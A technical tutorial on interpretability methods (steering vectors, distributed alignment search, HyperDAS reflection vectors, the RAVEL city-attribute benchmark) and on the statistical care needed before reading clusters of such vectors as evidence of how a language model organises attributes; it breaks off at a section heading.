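# Clustering of learned steering and reflection vectors by attribute, and what it shows about language models

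## What the vectors are and what their clustering is taken to show

A language model works out its next word from long lists of numbers, which it computes anew for each text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what those numbers encode, have learned to produce vectors that change the model's output when added to them. Adding the right vector at the right place makes the model say that Paris is in Japan, or answer in French instead of English. One project can produce thousands of such vectors. Researchers often plot them as points on a plane, colour each point by the property its vector changes, and check whether the colours separate. When they do, some researchers take this as a sign that the model itself stores the properties in separate places. That inference takes several steps, and any of them can fail without changing the plot.

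### Activations, directions and subspaces

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. We can treat this list as a vector h, an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which lets us add activations and measure the angles between them.

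A competent language model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France" and "Paris is a city where people speak" with "French". Models of this kind process text from left to right, so the activation at the token "Paris" is identical in both prompts. If the later layers use that activation for both answers, it has to encode both the country and the language, which raises the question of how the two share the activation space.

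In an invented example, activations have three numbers instead of 4,096. The activation for Paris is (2, 1, 5) and the one for Tokyo is (−2, −1, 3). The later layers take the country from the first number, the language from the second and everything else from the third. Country and language are attributes, which are properties that vary between cities. Here each has its own direction, which is the simplest arrangement. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a chosen set of directions. A single direction spans a line, and the country and language directions together span a plane. In a real model, the subspace for one attribute may need dozens or hundreds of directions.

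*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that, in real models, a single coordinate of an activation helps represent many concepts. Work on steering therefore makes a weaker assumption than the toy example does, namely that concepts correspond to directions or subspaces, which may lie at any angle to the coordinate axes. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) bases the whole mechanism of steering on it.

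### Steering vectors

Researchers add a steering vector v to an activation h to change a model's output in a chosen way. The operation is h ← h + αv, where α sets the strength. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering software EasySteer, distinguish between vectors derived by analysing activations and vectors learned through training.

Analysis mostly means taking a difference in means, the most widely used method according to *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. One collects N texts that show the property and M texts that lack it, records the activation h(y) for each text y at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

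v = (1/N) Σᵢ h(yᵢ⁺) − (1/M) Σⱼ h(yⱼ⁻)

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 synthetic texts on each side. It also tries a variant that trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart and uses the classifier's weights as the vector. Far fewer texts can be enough. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two or three requests per tool to steer models that call external tools, such as a weather service. It averages the activations for each tool's requests and subtracts one tool's average from another's. Applying this difference switched the model's call to the chosen tool in 56–78% of held-out pairs, depending on the model.

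For the cities, the positive texts could mention places in Japan and the negative ones places in France. With one city on each side, the toy numbers give v = (−4, −2, −2), which shifts the country, the language and everything else. Averaging over many cities removes whatever is peculiar to Tokyo or Paris, but not the language, because people speak Japanese in nearly all the cities of one group and French in nearly all those of the other. A difference in means includes every way the two groups differ, whatever the researcher calls it.

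The other route is gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a set of numbers a little at a time in whichever direction reduces an error. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, add a vector w to the activation of every token and adjust w until the model gives the highest probability it can to example responses that show the concept. In symbols, they choose w to maximise

Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x; h ← h + w)

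where x is the prompt and yₜ the t-th token of the response. The model's own weights stay fixed. Nothing in this objective ties w to the average activation of anything, and any vector that gets the responses out will do. That matters later on, because a cluster of trained vectors is in the first place a fact about what the training found.

### Swapping part of an activation

A steering vector pushes every activation by the same amount. An interchange intervention instead replaces part of an activation with the value it has when the model processes a different input. Say the base prompt is "Paris is in the country of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". Call the activation at "Paris" h and the one at "Tokyo" h′. Choose k directions of length 1, all perpendicular to one another, and write them as the rows of a matrix R. Then RᵀRh is the part of h that lies in the subspace those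 rows span, and the intervention is

h ← h + RᵀR(h′ − h)

The swap replaces everything inside the subspace with Tokyo's values and leaves the rest as it was for Paris. In the toy example, R = (1, 0, 0) turns (2, 1, 5) into (−2, 1, 5), which represents a city in Japan whose people speak French. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for another interpretability method, uses the same picture to explain what a clean intervention should achieve. If such swaps can change either country or language without disturbing the other, the two attributes are separable.

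The usual reason for swapping values, rather than adding noise or setting them to zero, is that a swap only sets a component to a value the model really produces (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025, *MIB*). When the swap is inside a subspace, this is true only of the swapped part, so the combined vector (−2, 1, 5) may be one that no city name produces.

The formula doesn't specify how to find R. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, propose distributed alignment search (DAS) for this, and they motivate it with a network small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden numbers are the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. Copying the first hidden number from a run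 on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) gives a sum of about 1.54, so the output stays "false", although changing the first input itself to 1 would make it "true". If both hidden pairs are rotated back by 20 degrees before the copy, and the result is rotated forward again afterward, the sum is about 1.88 and the output is "true". The hidden layer therefore does represent the first input separately, along a direction at an angle to the coordinate axes.

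DAS finds the angle by gradient descent. It starts with some rotation, performs the swap on many pairs of base and source prompts, and compares the model's answer after each swap with the answer expected if the swapped part represented the country and nothing else. The error is the cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the expected answer. Training changes only the rotation and leaves the target model (the model under study) fixed. Huang and colleagues save computation by learning only k of the 4,096 rows of R, with k between 32 and 2,048. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states the hypothesis behind the search, which is that the right transformation separates the activation into perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable, plus a remainder that has no effect on behaviour.

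A search of this kind always returns some R, and two results from Geiger and colleagues are reasons to interpret it carefully. In a version of the language model BERT, DAS found a subspace whose swaps behaved in every case as though it held the relation "this word entails that one". A second search split the same subspace almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the relation was the researchers' label for something more basic. They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. In small ones, the swaps did no better than chance. Once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, DAS began to find rotations that changed the output as desired, by searching through a large amount of random structure.

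### Reflection vectors

DAS learns one fixed subspace for each attribute. A newer method, HyperDAS, which Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, introduced, produces the subspace on demand from a phrase such as "the country of a city", and it does so by means of a reflection. For any non-zero vector v, the Householder reflection is the matrix

H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. H flips the component of a vector that lies along v and keeps the rest, so it acts as a mirror standing at right angles to v.

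In two dimensions, if v = (1, 1), then vᵀv = 2 and vvᵀ is the 2 × 2 matrix of ones, so H has zeros on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. H sends (1, 0) to (0, −1) and v to (−1, −1), and it leaves (1, −1) unchanged because that vector lies in the mirror. The length and sign of v don't affect H, so (1, 1), (3, 3) and (−1, −1) all give the same mirror.

HyperDAS keeps one shared matrix R′ and multiplies it by the reflection, R = R′H. A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the rows of R are still perpendicular and the interchange formula still applies. If R′ is the single row (1, 0), which selects the horizontal axis, then the reflection defined by v = (1, 1) turns it into (0, −1), which selects the vertical axis. HyperDAS uses v to select the subspace to swap, and doesn't add it to an activation like a steering vector. Points in plots of reflection vectors and steering vectors therefore represent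 quite different things, even if the plots look alike.

### The RAVEL benchmark

Much of the evidence on countries and languages comes from one dataset, RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models). It covers five types of entity, including Nobel laureates and verbs. Its largest part has 3,552 cities, with six attributes for each, and 150 prompt templates.

| Attribute | Distinct values in RAVEL | Paris | Tokyo |
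|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 158 | France | Japan |
| Language | 159 | French | Japanese |
| Latitude | 122 | about 49° N | about 36° N |
| Longitude | 317 | about 2° E | about 140° E |
| Timezone | 267 | Europe/Paris | Asia/Tokyo |
| Continent | 6 | Europe | Asia |

Huang and colleagues chose attributes that are related to different degrees. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its timezone allows a good guess at the country. Latitude and longitude are largely unrelated, but both are written as the same kind of number.

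Each example consists of a base prompt that asks for one attribute of a city, a source prompt that mentions another city, an attribute to target, and a label. The source prompt may also ask for an attribute, or it may be a Wikipedia sentence that only names the city. If the base prompt asks for the targeted attribute, the label is the source city's value; otherwise it is the base city's value. With Paris as base, Tokyo as source and country as target, the correct output is "Japan" when the base prompt asks for the country and "French" when it asks for the language. One division of the data tests on cities absent from training, and the other tests on unfamiliar wordings. For Llama2-7B, the benchmark keeps the 800 cities and 90 templates on which the model is most accurate (97.1% of its answers are correct), so that a failed swap is unlikely to be due to missing knowledge.

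Three scores summarise the outcome for a target attribute A:

- Cause(A) is the share of interventions that change A to the source city's value, among prompts that ask for A.
- Iso(A) is the share of interventions that leave the answer alone among prompts that ask for another attribute, averaged over the other attributes.
- Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Iso(A)].

The Disentangle score averages Cause and Iso, and it can be misleading without the two separate scores. An intervention that does nothing scores close to 0 on Cause and close to 1 on Iso, which gives it a Disentangle score of about 0.5.

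The labels also reflect a choice about how attributes ought to behave. When the country is swapped from France to Japan, the benchmark still counts "Europe" as the right continent for Paris, although no city in Japan is in Europe. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which tests on continent, country and language, notes that RAVEL's own high-level model supplies the rule for what a swap should do, whereas the paper's other tasks measure that rule from the model under study. Huang and colleagues allow that two attributes may not be fully separable in a given model, in which case no subspace can reach 1 on both scores. They treat such a failure as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies the benchmark to the language attribute in Llama-3.1-8B and turns Cause and Iso into the two halves of a training objective.

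### Principal component analysis

A few thousand vectors in 4,096 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so researchers reduce them with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average of all the vectors from each one, then finds the direction along which the results vary most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. A plot usually shows each vector's coordinates on the first two components. PCA doesn't use the attribute labels, which researchers add afterwards as colours. Since a projection cannot lengthen a distance, a gap between two groups on the plot is also a gap in the full space. The size of the gap is harder to judge, because subtracting the average removes what the vectors have in common. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) point almost the same way, with a cosine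 similarity of 0.98 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). After the subtraction they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), which appear at opposite ends of the plot.

Huang and colleagues apply PCA to the activations themselves rather than to learned vectors, and Wu and colleagues, in *AXBENCH*, use the first principal component of a set of activations as a steering vector. A cluster among activations shows something about what the target model computes when it processes city names, while a cluster among vectors trained to act on activations shows this less directly.

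### From a plot to a claim about the model

Sun and colleagues plotted reflection vectors for the six city attributes, found a cluster for each, and took the clusters to indicate that HyperDAS learns a different subspace for every attribute. They went on to suggest, with a "might", that the method works because different attributes sit in different subspaces of the model's representation of a city. Written out in full, the reasoning contains four claims:

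1. The vectors form groups by attribute.
2. The subspaces that the vectors define differ from group to group.
3. The target model itself keeps the attributes apart.
4. The model uses that separation when it answers.

Each claim needs its own evidence. One can determine whether the vectors form groups from the distances and angles among them, without running the target model again.

Distinct reflection vectors can define the same subspace. In three dimensions, if R′ is the row (1, 0, 0), the reflection vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) select the same subspace because both reflections leave the first axis unchanged. Yet the two vectors are perpendicular and would appear far apart in a plot. Testing whether the subspaces differ therefore requires comparing the matrices R, for example by principal angles, which measure how far two subspaces differ direction by direction.

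Even if the subspaces differ, the difference could come from the training rather than the target model. A hypernetwork that receives the word "country" in one case and "language" in another could produce different vectors just because its inputs differ. To show that the target model separates the attributes, one has to intervene on it using cities held out of training and get high Cause and Iso scores together. Even this needs a control, because researchers were also able to manipulate random networks with DAS.

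A model can also hold information that is easy to extract but that it does not use. In a study of tool calling, Wu and colleagues could tell from the activations of untuned Gemma and Llama models which tool a request needed, though these models were poor at producing the call. A separate text encoder that saw only the request did about as well, so the activations might have revealed only the request's topic. Steering gave better evidence because it changed the calls, but at the last layer a vector can do that just by raising the score of the tool's name. They therefore compared the steering direction, layer by layer, with a second direction built only to raise that score. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, the steering direction switched more calls than the second one, so they argue that it captures part of the choice before the model starts to write the name.

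## Collecting the vectors, running the analysis and measuring the clusters

The choices made before plotting a set of vectors, starting with what counts as one observation, affect whether the vectors appear to cluster by attribute.

### Choosing the unit

The number of points in a plot of the six city attributes depends on how the researcher collects the vectors. Computing one difference in means per attribute over all the cities gives only six vectors, one per group, so there is nothing to cluster. HyperDAS gives far more, because its hypernetwork produces a new reflection vector for every pair of prompts. Sun and colleagues collected one vector from each test example and sampled 1,000 per attribute, which gives 6,000 points for six attributes. A researcher can also repeat the whole training several times, with a new random start and a new selection of cities, and keep one vector per attribute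 from each run.

Vectors from one run may resemble each other for reasons that have nothing to do with the target model, since the same trained network produced them all. Statisticians measure this kind of resemblance with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 when members of a batch are no more alike than members of different batches, and 1 when they are identical. For an average taken over m vectors from one run, the effective number of independent observations is

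m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 2. A thousand points per colour can show that one trained hypernetwork responds consistently to requests for a country, but several training runs are needed to test whether another hypernetwork would produce the same groups.

### Crossing the attributes

A difference in means between Japanese and French cities also contains the language. The remedy is to pick cities in which country and language vary independently. Switzerland and Belgium both have French-speaking and German-speaking towns:

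| | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Geneva | Zurich |
| Belgium | Liège | Eupen |

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, the first being 2 for Switzerland and −2 for Belgium, and the second 1 for French and −1 for German. If all four combinations of country and language are equally represented, the Swiss average minus the Belgian average is (4, 0), and the French average minus the German average is (0, 2), so each vector changes only one attribute. With only French-speaking Geneva and German-speaking Eupen, in Belgium, both differences would be (4, 2), and the country and language vectors would be identical.

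Cramér's V measures how closely two sets of labels are associated. It is worth reporting because it is 0 for the full grid and 1 for Geneva and Eupen alone, and most real collections of cities fall in between. For learned vectors, the researcher should also use the same pairs of cities and the same prompts when training for country and language. Otherwise the groups may differ because they came from different cities. Crossing controls only for these two attributes, so other differences between the groups, such as the wording of the request, need their own controls.

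### Fixing length and sign

PCA responds to any variation among the vectors, including differences in length. If training made the country vectors twice as long as the language vectors, the first component could separate the groups by length alone. Dividing each vector by its length removes this problem. But a steering vector's length affects how strongly it acts and may be informative, so researchers who divide it out should report it separately.

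The sign of a trained steering vector matters because adding −v to an activation does the opposite of adding v. Some methods, however, use the first principal component of a set of activations as the steering vector, and PCA doesn't determine which way a component points. To choose the sign, the EasySteer software of Xu and colleagues projects the positive and negative examples onto v and reverses v if the positive examples have the lower average. The sign of a reflection vector doesn't matter, since v and −v define the same mirror. Reflection vectors can therefore be compared by the absolute value of their cosine, or each vector can be replaced with the matrix vvᵀ/(vᵀv), which doesn't depend on the sign or length of v.

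A single reversed vector can dominate the plot. In the four-vector example below, reversing one country vector makes the first component carry more than 99% of the variance, and that component only separates the reversed vector from the other three. The rule that fixes the signs has to be the same for all attributes, because aligning the country vectors with one reference and the language vectors with another would build the groups into the data.

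### Subtracting the mean and running PCA

Let v̄ be the average of the n vectors. PCA works from the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)(vᵢ − v̄)ᵀ

The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches without turning. Each component's eigenvalue λ is the variance along that direction, and its share of the total variance is λ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The groups should be about equal in size. If country supplies 900 vectors and language 100, the average lies close to the country group and variation within that group dominates C.

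For example, two country vectors could be (10, 1, 0, 0.2) and (10, 1, 0, −0.2), and two language vectors could be (10, 0, 1, 0.2) and (10, 0, 1, −0.2). The 10 represents everything the vectors have in common, the middle two numbers represent the attribute, and the last number represents differences between examples. Any country vector and any language vector have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so the two groups point in almost the same direction.

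The average of the four vectors is (10, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5, ±0.2) for country and (0, −0.5, 0.5, ±0.2) for language. The first component is (0, 1, −1, 0)/√2. Both country vectors have a coordinate of 0.71 along it and both language vectors have −0.71, which gives a variance of 0.5. The second component is the last coordinate, with a variance of 0.04. The first component accounts for 0.5/0.54, or 92.6%, of the variance, and the plot shows two groups far apart.

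That 92.6% is a share of the differences among the vectors. Each original vector has a squared length of 101.04, and subtracting the mean vector leaves an average of only 0.54, about half of one percent. The groups can therefore separate cleanly in the plot even when the differences between them are a very small part of each vector. Without the subtraction, the first component would be the direction of the mean, which accounts for 99.5% of the squared length and doesn't separate the groups at all. The plot doesn't show whether the small remaining part produces all of the vector's effect on the target model or none of it.

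### How much the plot leaves out

Real vectors rarely fit on two axes as neatly as these four, so a plot should label each axis with its share of the variance, and the accompanying report should give the number of components needed to reach a fixed share. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives such figures for vectors that represent characters a chat model can play, such as a bard, a ghost or a reviewer. For each of 275 roles, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which makes 1,200 responses per role from each model. Another language model judged whether each response played the role fully, somewhat or not at all. A role vector is the average activation at a middle layer over the tokens of the responses that passed.

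They subtracted the mean of all role vectors and ran PCA. It took 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama, so a two-axis plot would leave out more than 30% of the variance in all three models.

The first component ran from fantastical characters to roles that resemble the model's default assistant. To check this reading, Lu and colleagues computed a second vector by subtracting the average activation for fully played roles from the default assistant's average activation. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer, and adding it to activations changed how readily the models took on other roles. They recommend using this second vector for work on other models, because the first component may not mean the same thing there. Gemma's third component, for example, had almost nothing in common with the other two models'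 third components.

Lu and colleagues had fewer independent observations than vectors, of which there were between 377 and 463, because one role can supply both a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector. When they projected 18,777 ordinary chat responses onto the role components, the components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations. Directions that explain nearly all the variation within a chosen set of vectors can explain much less of the variation in the model's activations in normal use.

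The design of a study also puts a ceiling on how many dimensions the differences between groups can fill. Say there are k groups, with n_g vectors in group g and group average μ_g. After the overall mean v̄ is gone, the group averages satisfy

Σ_g n_g (μ_g − v̄) = 0

so any one of them follows from the others, and together they span at most k − 1 dimensions. Two attributes always lie on a line. If the groups are equal in size, their centred averages are exact opposites whatever the model does, so it means nothing that country and language sit at opposite ends of an axis. The averages of three attributes fit in a plane, and those of the six city attributes need at most five dimensions. When the vectors within each group are nearly identical, five components will therefore carry almost all the variance in a study of six attributes, and this low number is no discovery about the target model.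 The 4 to 19 components for the role vectors are more informative, because a few hundred roles could have filled a few hundred dimensions.

The same limit can make the groups look less separated in a plot than they are in the data. Six groups may need all five dimensions to separate, and two of them may overlap on the first two axes but be well separated on the fourth.

### Cosines and silhouettes

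For these reasons, the measurements should come from the full vectors as well as from the plot. The two simplest are the within-group cosine, which is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of different vectors with the same label, and the between-group cosine, which is the mean over all pairs with different labels. In the four-vector example, they are 0.999 and 0.990 before subtracting the mean, and 0.85 and −0.93 afterwards. Reporting only the values after subtraction would suggest that country and language vectors point in opposite directions, when the original vectors point in almost the same direction.

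Cosines also depend on the kind of vector being compared. Sun and colleagues report high cosines among all their city vectors, as in the example, which suggests that the vectors share a large component. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) studies verb tense and aspect (whether an action is finished or still going on). It compares directions computed as differences between classes, which cancels any component the classes share. The mean cosine between tense and aspect directions was 0.045 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.118 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper concludes that the models largely encode tense and aspect in independent subspaces. Low cosines alone are not enough to support that conclusion, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with cosines that have a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016.

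The silhouette score compares each vector's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. For vector i, let a(i) be the mean distance to the other members of its group, and b(i) the mean distance to the members of another group, taking whichever group makes this smallest. Then

s(i) = [b(i) − a(i)] / max[a(i), b(i)]

and the score for the whole set is the average of s(i). It ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means tight groups far apart, a value near 0 means that the groups run into each other, and a negative value means that vectors tend to be closer to another group than to their own. In the four-vector example, each vector is 0.4 from its partner and on average 1.44 from the other group, so s = (1.44 − 0.4)/1.44, or about 0.72. Subtracting the mean doesn't change this, because it moves all the vectors by the same amount.

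The choice of distance changes the silhouette score, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which distance was used. Some studies measure distance as 1 minus the cosine, including *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025), which examines how models represent words. By that measure, the same four uncentred vectors score 0.92. For vectors of equal length, 1 minus the cosine is proportional to the squared Euclidean distance, and squaring exaggerates the contrast between near and far.

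The silhouette score also falls as dimensions are added, so it can be much lower in the full space than in the plot. For example, suppose a thousand country vectors and a thousand language vectors have 4,096 numbers each. The two group averages are 1.41 apart, as in the small example, but every coordinate of every vector also has random noise with a standard deviation of 3/64. Along the line between the averages, the noise is only about 0.05, so PCA will show two tight clouds. Over all 4,096 coordinates, the noise adds up to a length of about 3 per vector. Two vectors from the same group are then about √18 = 4.24 apart and two from different groups about √20 = 4.47, which gives a silhouette score of only 0.05. The score is low even though the groups differ reliably in one direction, because that direction accounts for a small part of the difference between any two vectors.

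*Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2025), which studies how models represent words like "uh-huh" and "um", reports silhouette scores both in the original space and after PCA to 100 dimensions. It estimates the uncertainty of its average scores by resampling the data 1,000 times. Such resampling needs care with small groups, because it picks some vectors more than once, and copies of the same vector are at distance zero from each other, which makes the group look tighter than it is. Cluster averages used as steering vectors should be computed in the full space. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) uses PCA only to assign vectors to clusters, then averages the original vectors.

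### Projections that use the labels

PCA has the advantage of ignoring the labels. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the labels to find the projection that best separates the groups. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* computes silhouette scores for the full representations, the PCA projections and the LDA projections. Comparing these scores helps distinguish groups that stand out in the overall variation from groups that are present but faint.

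LDA, like any linear classifier, can find a separation between groups that don't really differ. Suppose each of n vectors is randomly labelled +1 or −1. A classifier can separate them by label if there are weights w and an offset c such that w·vᵢ + c equals the label of vector i, for every i. This gives n equations with d + 1 unknowns, where d is the number of dimensions. The equations always have a solution if d is at least n − 1 and the points are in general position (here, no point lies in the flat space through the others). In two dimensions, for example, a straight line can separate three points that form a triangle however they are labelled, but it can't separate the four corners of a square if one diagonal's corners are labelled +1 and the other's −1. With 4,096 dimensions, any labelling of up to 4,097 vectors in general position is linearly separable.

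Perfect separation of the vectors a classifier was trained on is therefore not evidence of anything unless there are more vectors than that, and even then it can be mostly overfitting. One can guard against this by fitting the projection on one set of vectors and measuring the clusters on another. *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025) does this for speech sounds, reducing the representations to 36 dimensions, by PCA and by LDA, and computing the silhouettes on speakers not used in the fitting. Holding out whole speakers is stricter than holding out recordings, because recordings of the same person resemble each other. For vectors about cities, one would hold out whole cities and, if possible, whole training runs.

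### Comparing unlabelled clusters with the attributes

Another approach is to let a clustering algorithm group the vectors without the labels, and then check how well its clusters match the attributes. The Rand index is the share of all pairs of vectors on which the two groupings agree, either because both put the pair together or because both keep it apart. Chance alone produces many agreements, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

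ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (1 − expected RI)

where the expected value is the average over random groupings with the same cluster sizes. The ARI is 1 for a perfect match, about 0 for a chance match, and negative when the match is worse than chance. Suppose an algorithm puts each of the four example vectors in a cluster of its own. It agrees with the labels on the four country–language pairs and disagrees on the other two, so the Rand index is 0.67. The expected index is also 0.67, and the ARI is 0.

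The ARI depends on how many clusters the algorithm makes. *Scaling Self-Supervised Speech Models Uncovers Deep Linguistic Relationships* (2026), which compares clusters of 49 spoken languages with known language families, therefore reports it for every number of clusters from 2 to 20. Picking the number with the best ARI would use the labels to tune the clustering. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* chooses the number of clusters from the vectors alone, by tracking how much each added cluster reduces the average distance between vectors and their cluster centres.

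*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) clusters prompts in different languages and shows how far the measures can diverge. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents a model's activation as a long list of feature values, most of them zero. Each data point was the list of feature values for one prompt, so the clusters are of the model's own activations, not of vectors trained to change them. The method applies PCA, links each prompt to its nearest neighbours, and divides the resulting graph into communities. To test how much the settings mattered, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran it 18 times on 200 prompts in each of 17 languages, varying the number of components, the number of neighbours and how finely the graph was divided. The main benchmark used 500 prompts in each of 20 languages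 and compared the method with two standard clustering algorithms.

| Data | Method | ARI | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 languages, 200 prompts each | Neighbour network, 18 settings | 0.016 to 0.031 | 0.29 to 0.43 |
| 20 languages, 500 prompts each | Neighbour network | 0.315 | 0.005 |
| 20 languages, 500 prompts each | Agglomerative clustering | 0.130 | 0.078 |
| 20 languages, 500 prompts each | K-means | 0.118 | 0.112 |
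| 20 languages, 500 prompts each | Random assignment | 0.000 | −0.042 |

With 17 languages, the ARI stayed close to chance at every setting, while the silhouette looked respectable. The silhouette varied with the settings even though the prompts and their languages stayed the same, so it must describe the clusters that the algorithm found. It shows that these clusters were fairly compact, but not whether they matched the languages. Among the three real methods in the benchmark, the one with the highest ARI has the lowest silhouette. A silhouette computed for the attribute labels measures something different from one computed for discovered clusters, so a report has to state which one it gives.

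Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the low ARI to the smaller amount of data, and present the 18 runs as a test of whether the settings matter, not of absolute performance. The number of clusters is another likely cause. The algorithm split the 17 languages into 185 to 396 clusters, with 271 at the default settings. In the benchmark, the homogeneity (0.548) and completeness (0.525) imply the equivalent of about 23 equal-sized clusters, close to the true 20. But splitting can't fully explain the low ARI, which would have been at least about 0.10 if each of the 271 clusters had contained a single language. The default settings gave 0.024, so many clusters must have mixed languages. The 17-language runs alone give no basis for saying that the feature activations cluster by language, although the benchmark showed moderate agreement.

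### A permutation test

None of these measures comes with a threshold that separates real groups from chance. A label-permutation test supplies one from the data. Choose a statistic T, such as the within-group cosine minus the between-group cosine, or the silhouette for the attribute labels. Compute it for the true labels. Then shuffle the labels B times, and compute it again after each shuffle. The p-value is

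p = (1 + number of shuffles with T at least as large as the true one) / (B + 1)

A small value means that randomly assigned labels would rarely match the vectors so well. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it only has to be fitted once for all the shuffles. LDA does use them, so it has to be refitted after each shuffle. Otherwise the test would compare a projection fitted to the real labels with shuffled labels that had no projection fitted to them.

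When there are few vectors, one can check every possible grouping. The four example vectors can form two pairs in only three ways. The true pairing has a silhouette of 0.72, and the other two have −0.34 and −0.38. The true pairing has the highest silhouette of the three, so p = 1/3, which is the lowest p-value possible for four vectors split into two pairs, however well the pairs separate.

The shuffle has to move whole independent units. For the role vectors, a role's two vectors would stay together whenever the label belongs to the role. Suppose ten training runs, five for country and five for language, each produce 1,000 vectors. Shuffling the labels of all 10,000 vectors individually would ignore the resemblance between vectors from the same run, so almost any difference between runs would look significant. Shuffling the ten run labels instead gives 126 distinct arrangements, so the smallest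 possible p-value is 1/126, about 0.008.

A HyperDAS run that covers several attributes produces country vectors and language vectors together. The permutation test then swaps the two labels within some runs and not others, so six runs give 32 distinct arrangements and a smallest possible p-value of about 0.03. A single run gives only one distinct arrangement, so p is always 1, however many vectors the run produced. The test also requires vectors from different runs to be comparable. Steering vectors for the same layer are comparable because they all act on the same activations. Reflection vectors may not be if the runs have different matrices R′, in which case one has to compare the subspaces instead.

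## Reflection vectors for country, language and other attributes of cities

The six clusters of city vectors come from the hypernetwork in HyperDAS, which chooses both the subspace and the token for the swap. With DAS, a researcher has to choose the token beforehand. Sun and colleagues' target model was Llama3-8B, another open model from Meta. Most of the same team also built a related system that generates steering vectors, whose geometry was harder to interpret.

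### From a description to a changed answer

Say the base prompt is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of" and the source prompt is "I love Paris". Llama3-8B completes the base prompt with "Austria". To change the answer to "France", the user supplies the instruction "Localize the country of the city", and the method goes through five steps:

1. Llama3-8B processes both prompts, and HyperDAS records the activations.
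2. The hypernetwork, which is a transformer like the target model, processes the instruction. Cross-attention lets it use the recorded activations as well: at each position in the instruction, it computes a weighted average of them, with weights that depend on what the position represents.
3. The hypernetwork scores every pairing of a source token with a base token. An extra row of scores, called "self", stands for leaving a base token as it is. Here, the best pairing would be "Paris" with "nna", the last piece into which the model splits "Vienna".
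4. The hypernetwork outputs a reflection vector v. Its reflection H turns the shared matrix R′ into R = R′H, whose rows span the subspace for country.
5. Inside that subspace, the activation at "nna" takes the values from "Paris". Llama3-8B computes its remaining layers from the altered activation and completes the prompt with "France".

In the toy example with three numbers per activation (country, language and everything else), Paris was (2, 1, 5). Suppose Vienna is (3, −2, 4) and R′ is the single row (0, 0, 1). For country, the hypernetwork could output v = (1, 0, −1). This reflection exchanges the first and third axes, so R becomes (1, 0, 0). Replacing Vienna's country value with Paris's then gives (2, −2, 4), a German-speaking city in France. For language, v = (0, 1, −1) gives R = (0, 1, 0), and the same kind of swap gives (3, 1, 4), a French-speaking city in Austria. The two reflection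 vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though the subspaces they select are perpendicular, because both reflections start from the same row R′ and so both vectors have −1 in the last place.

The trained hypernetwork's pairings were less tidy than "Paris" with "nna". For three-token city names, the version that scored best took its values from the last token of the source city in at least 95% of cases, but usually inserted them at the second-to-last token of the base city. It also selected more than one token in 53% of cases. Sun and colleagues also trained a symmetric version by randomly switching the order of the two prompts, and it tended to use the last token of both names.

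The choice of token also changed with the layer. HyperDAS worked best around layer 15 of Llama3-8B's 32 layers, where it mostly intervened on the city's name. At layer 29 it often selected punctuation in JSON-formatted base prompts, although earlier work had not found attributes at such tokens. Activations at different tokens encode different things, so vectors could form groups because they act at different tokens. Marking the token in a plot of the vectors would help to rule this out.

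### Hiding the question from the hypernetwork

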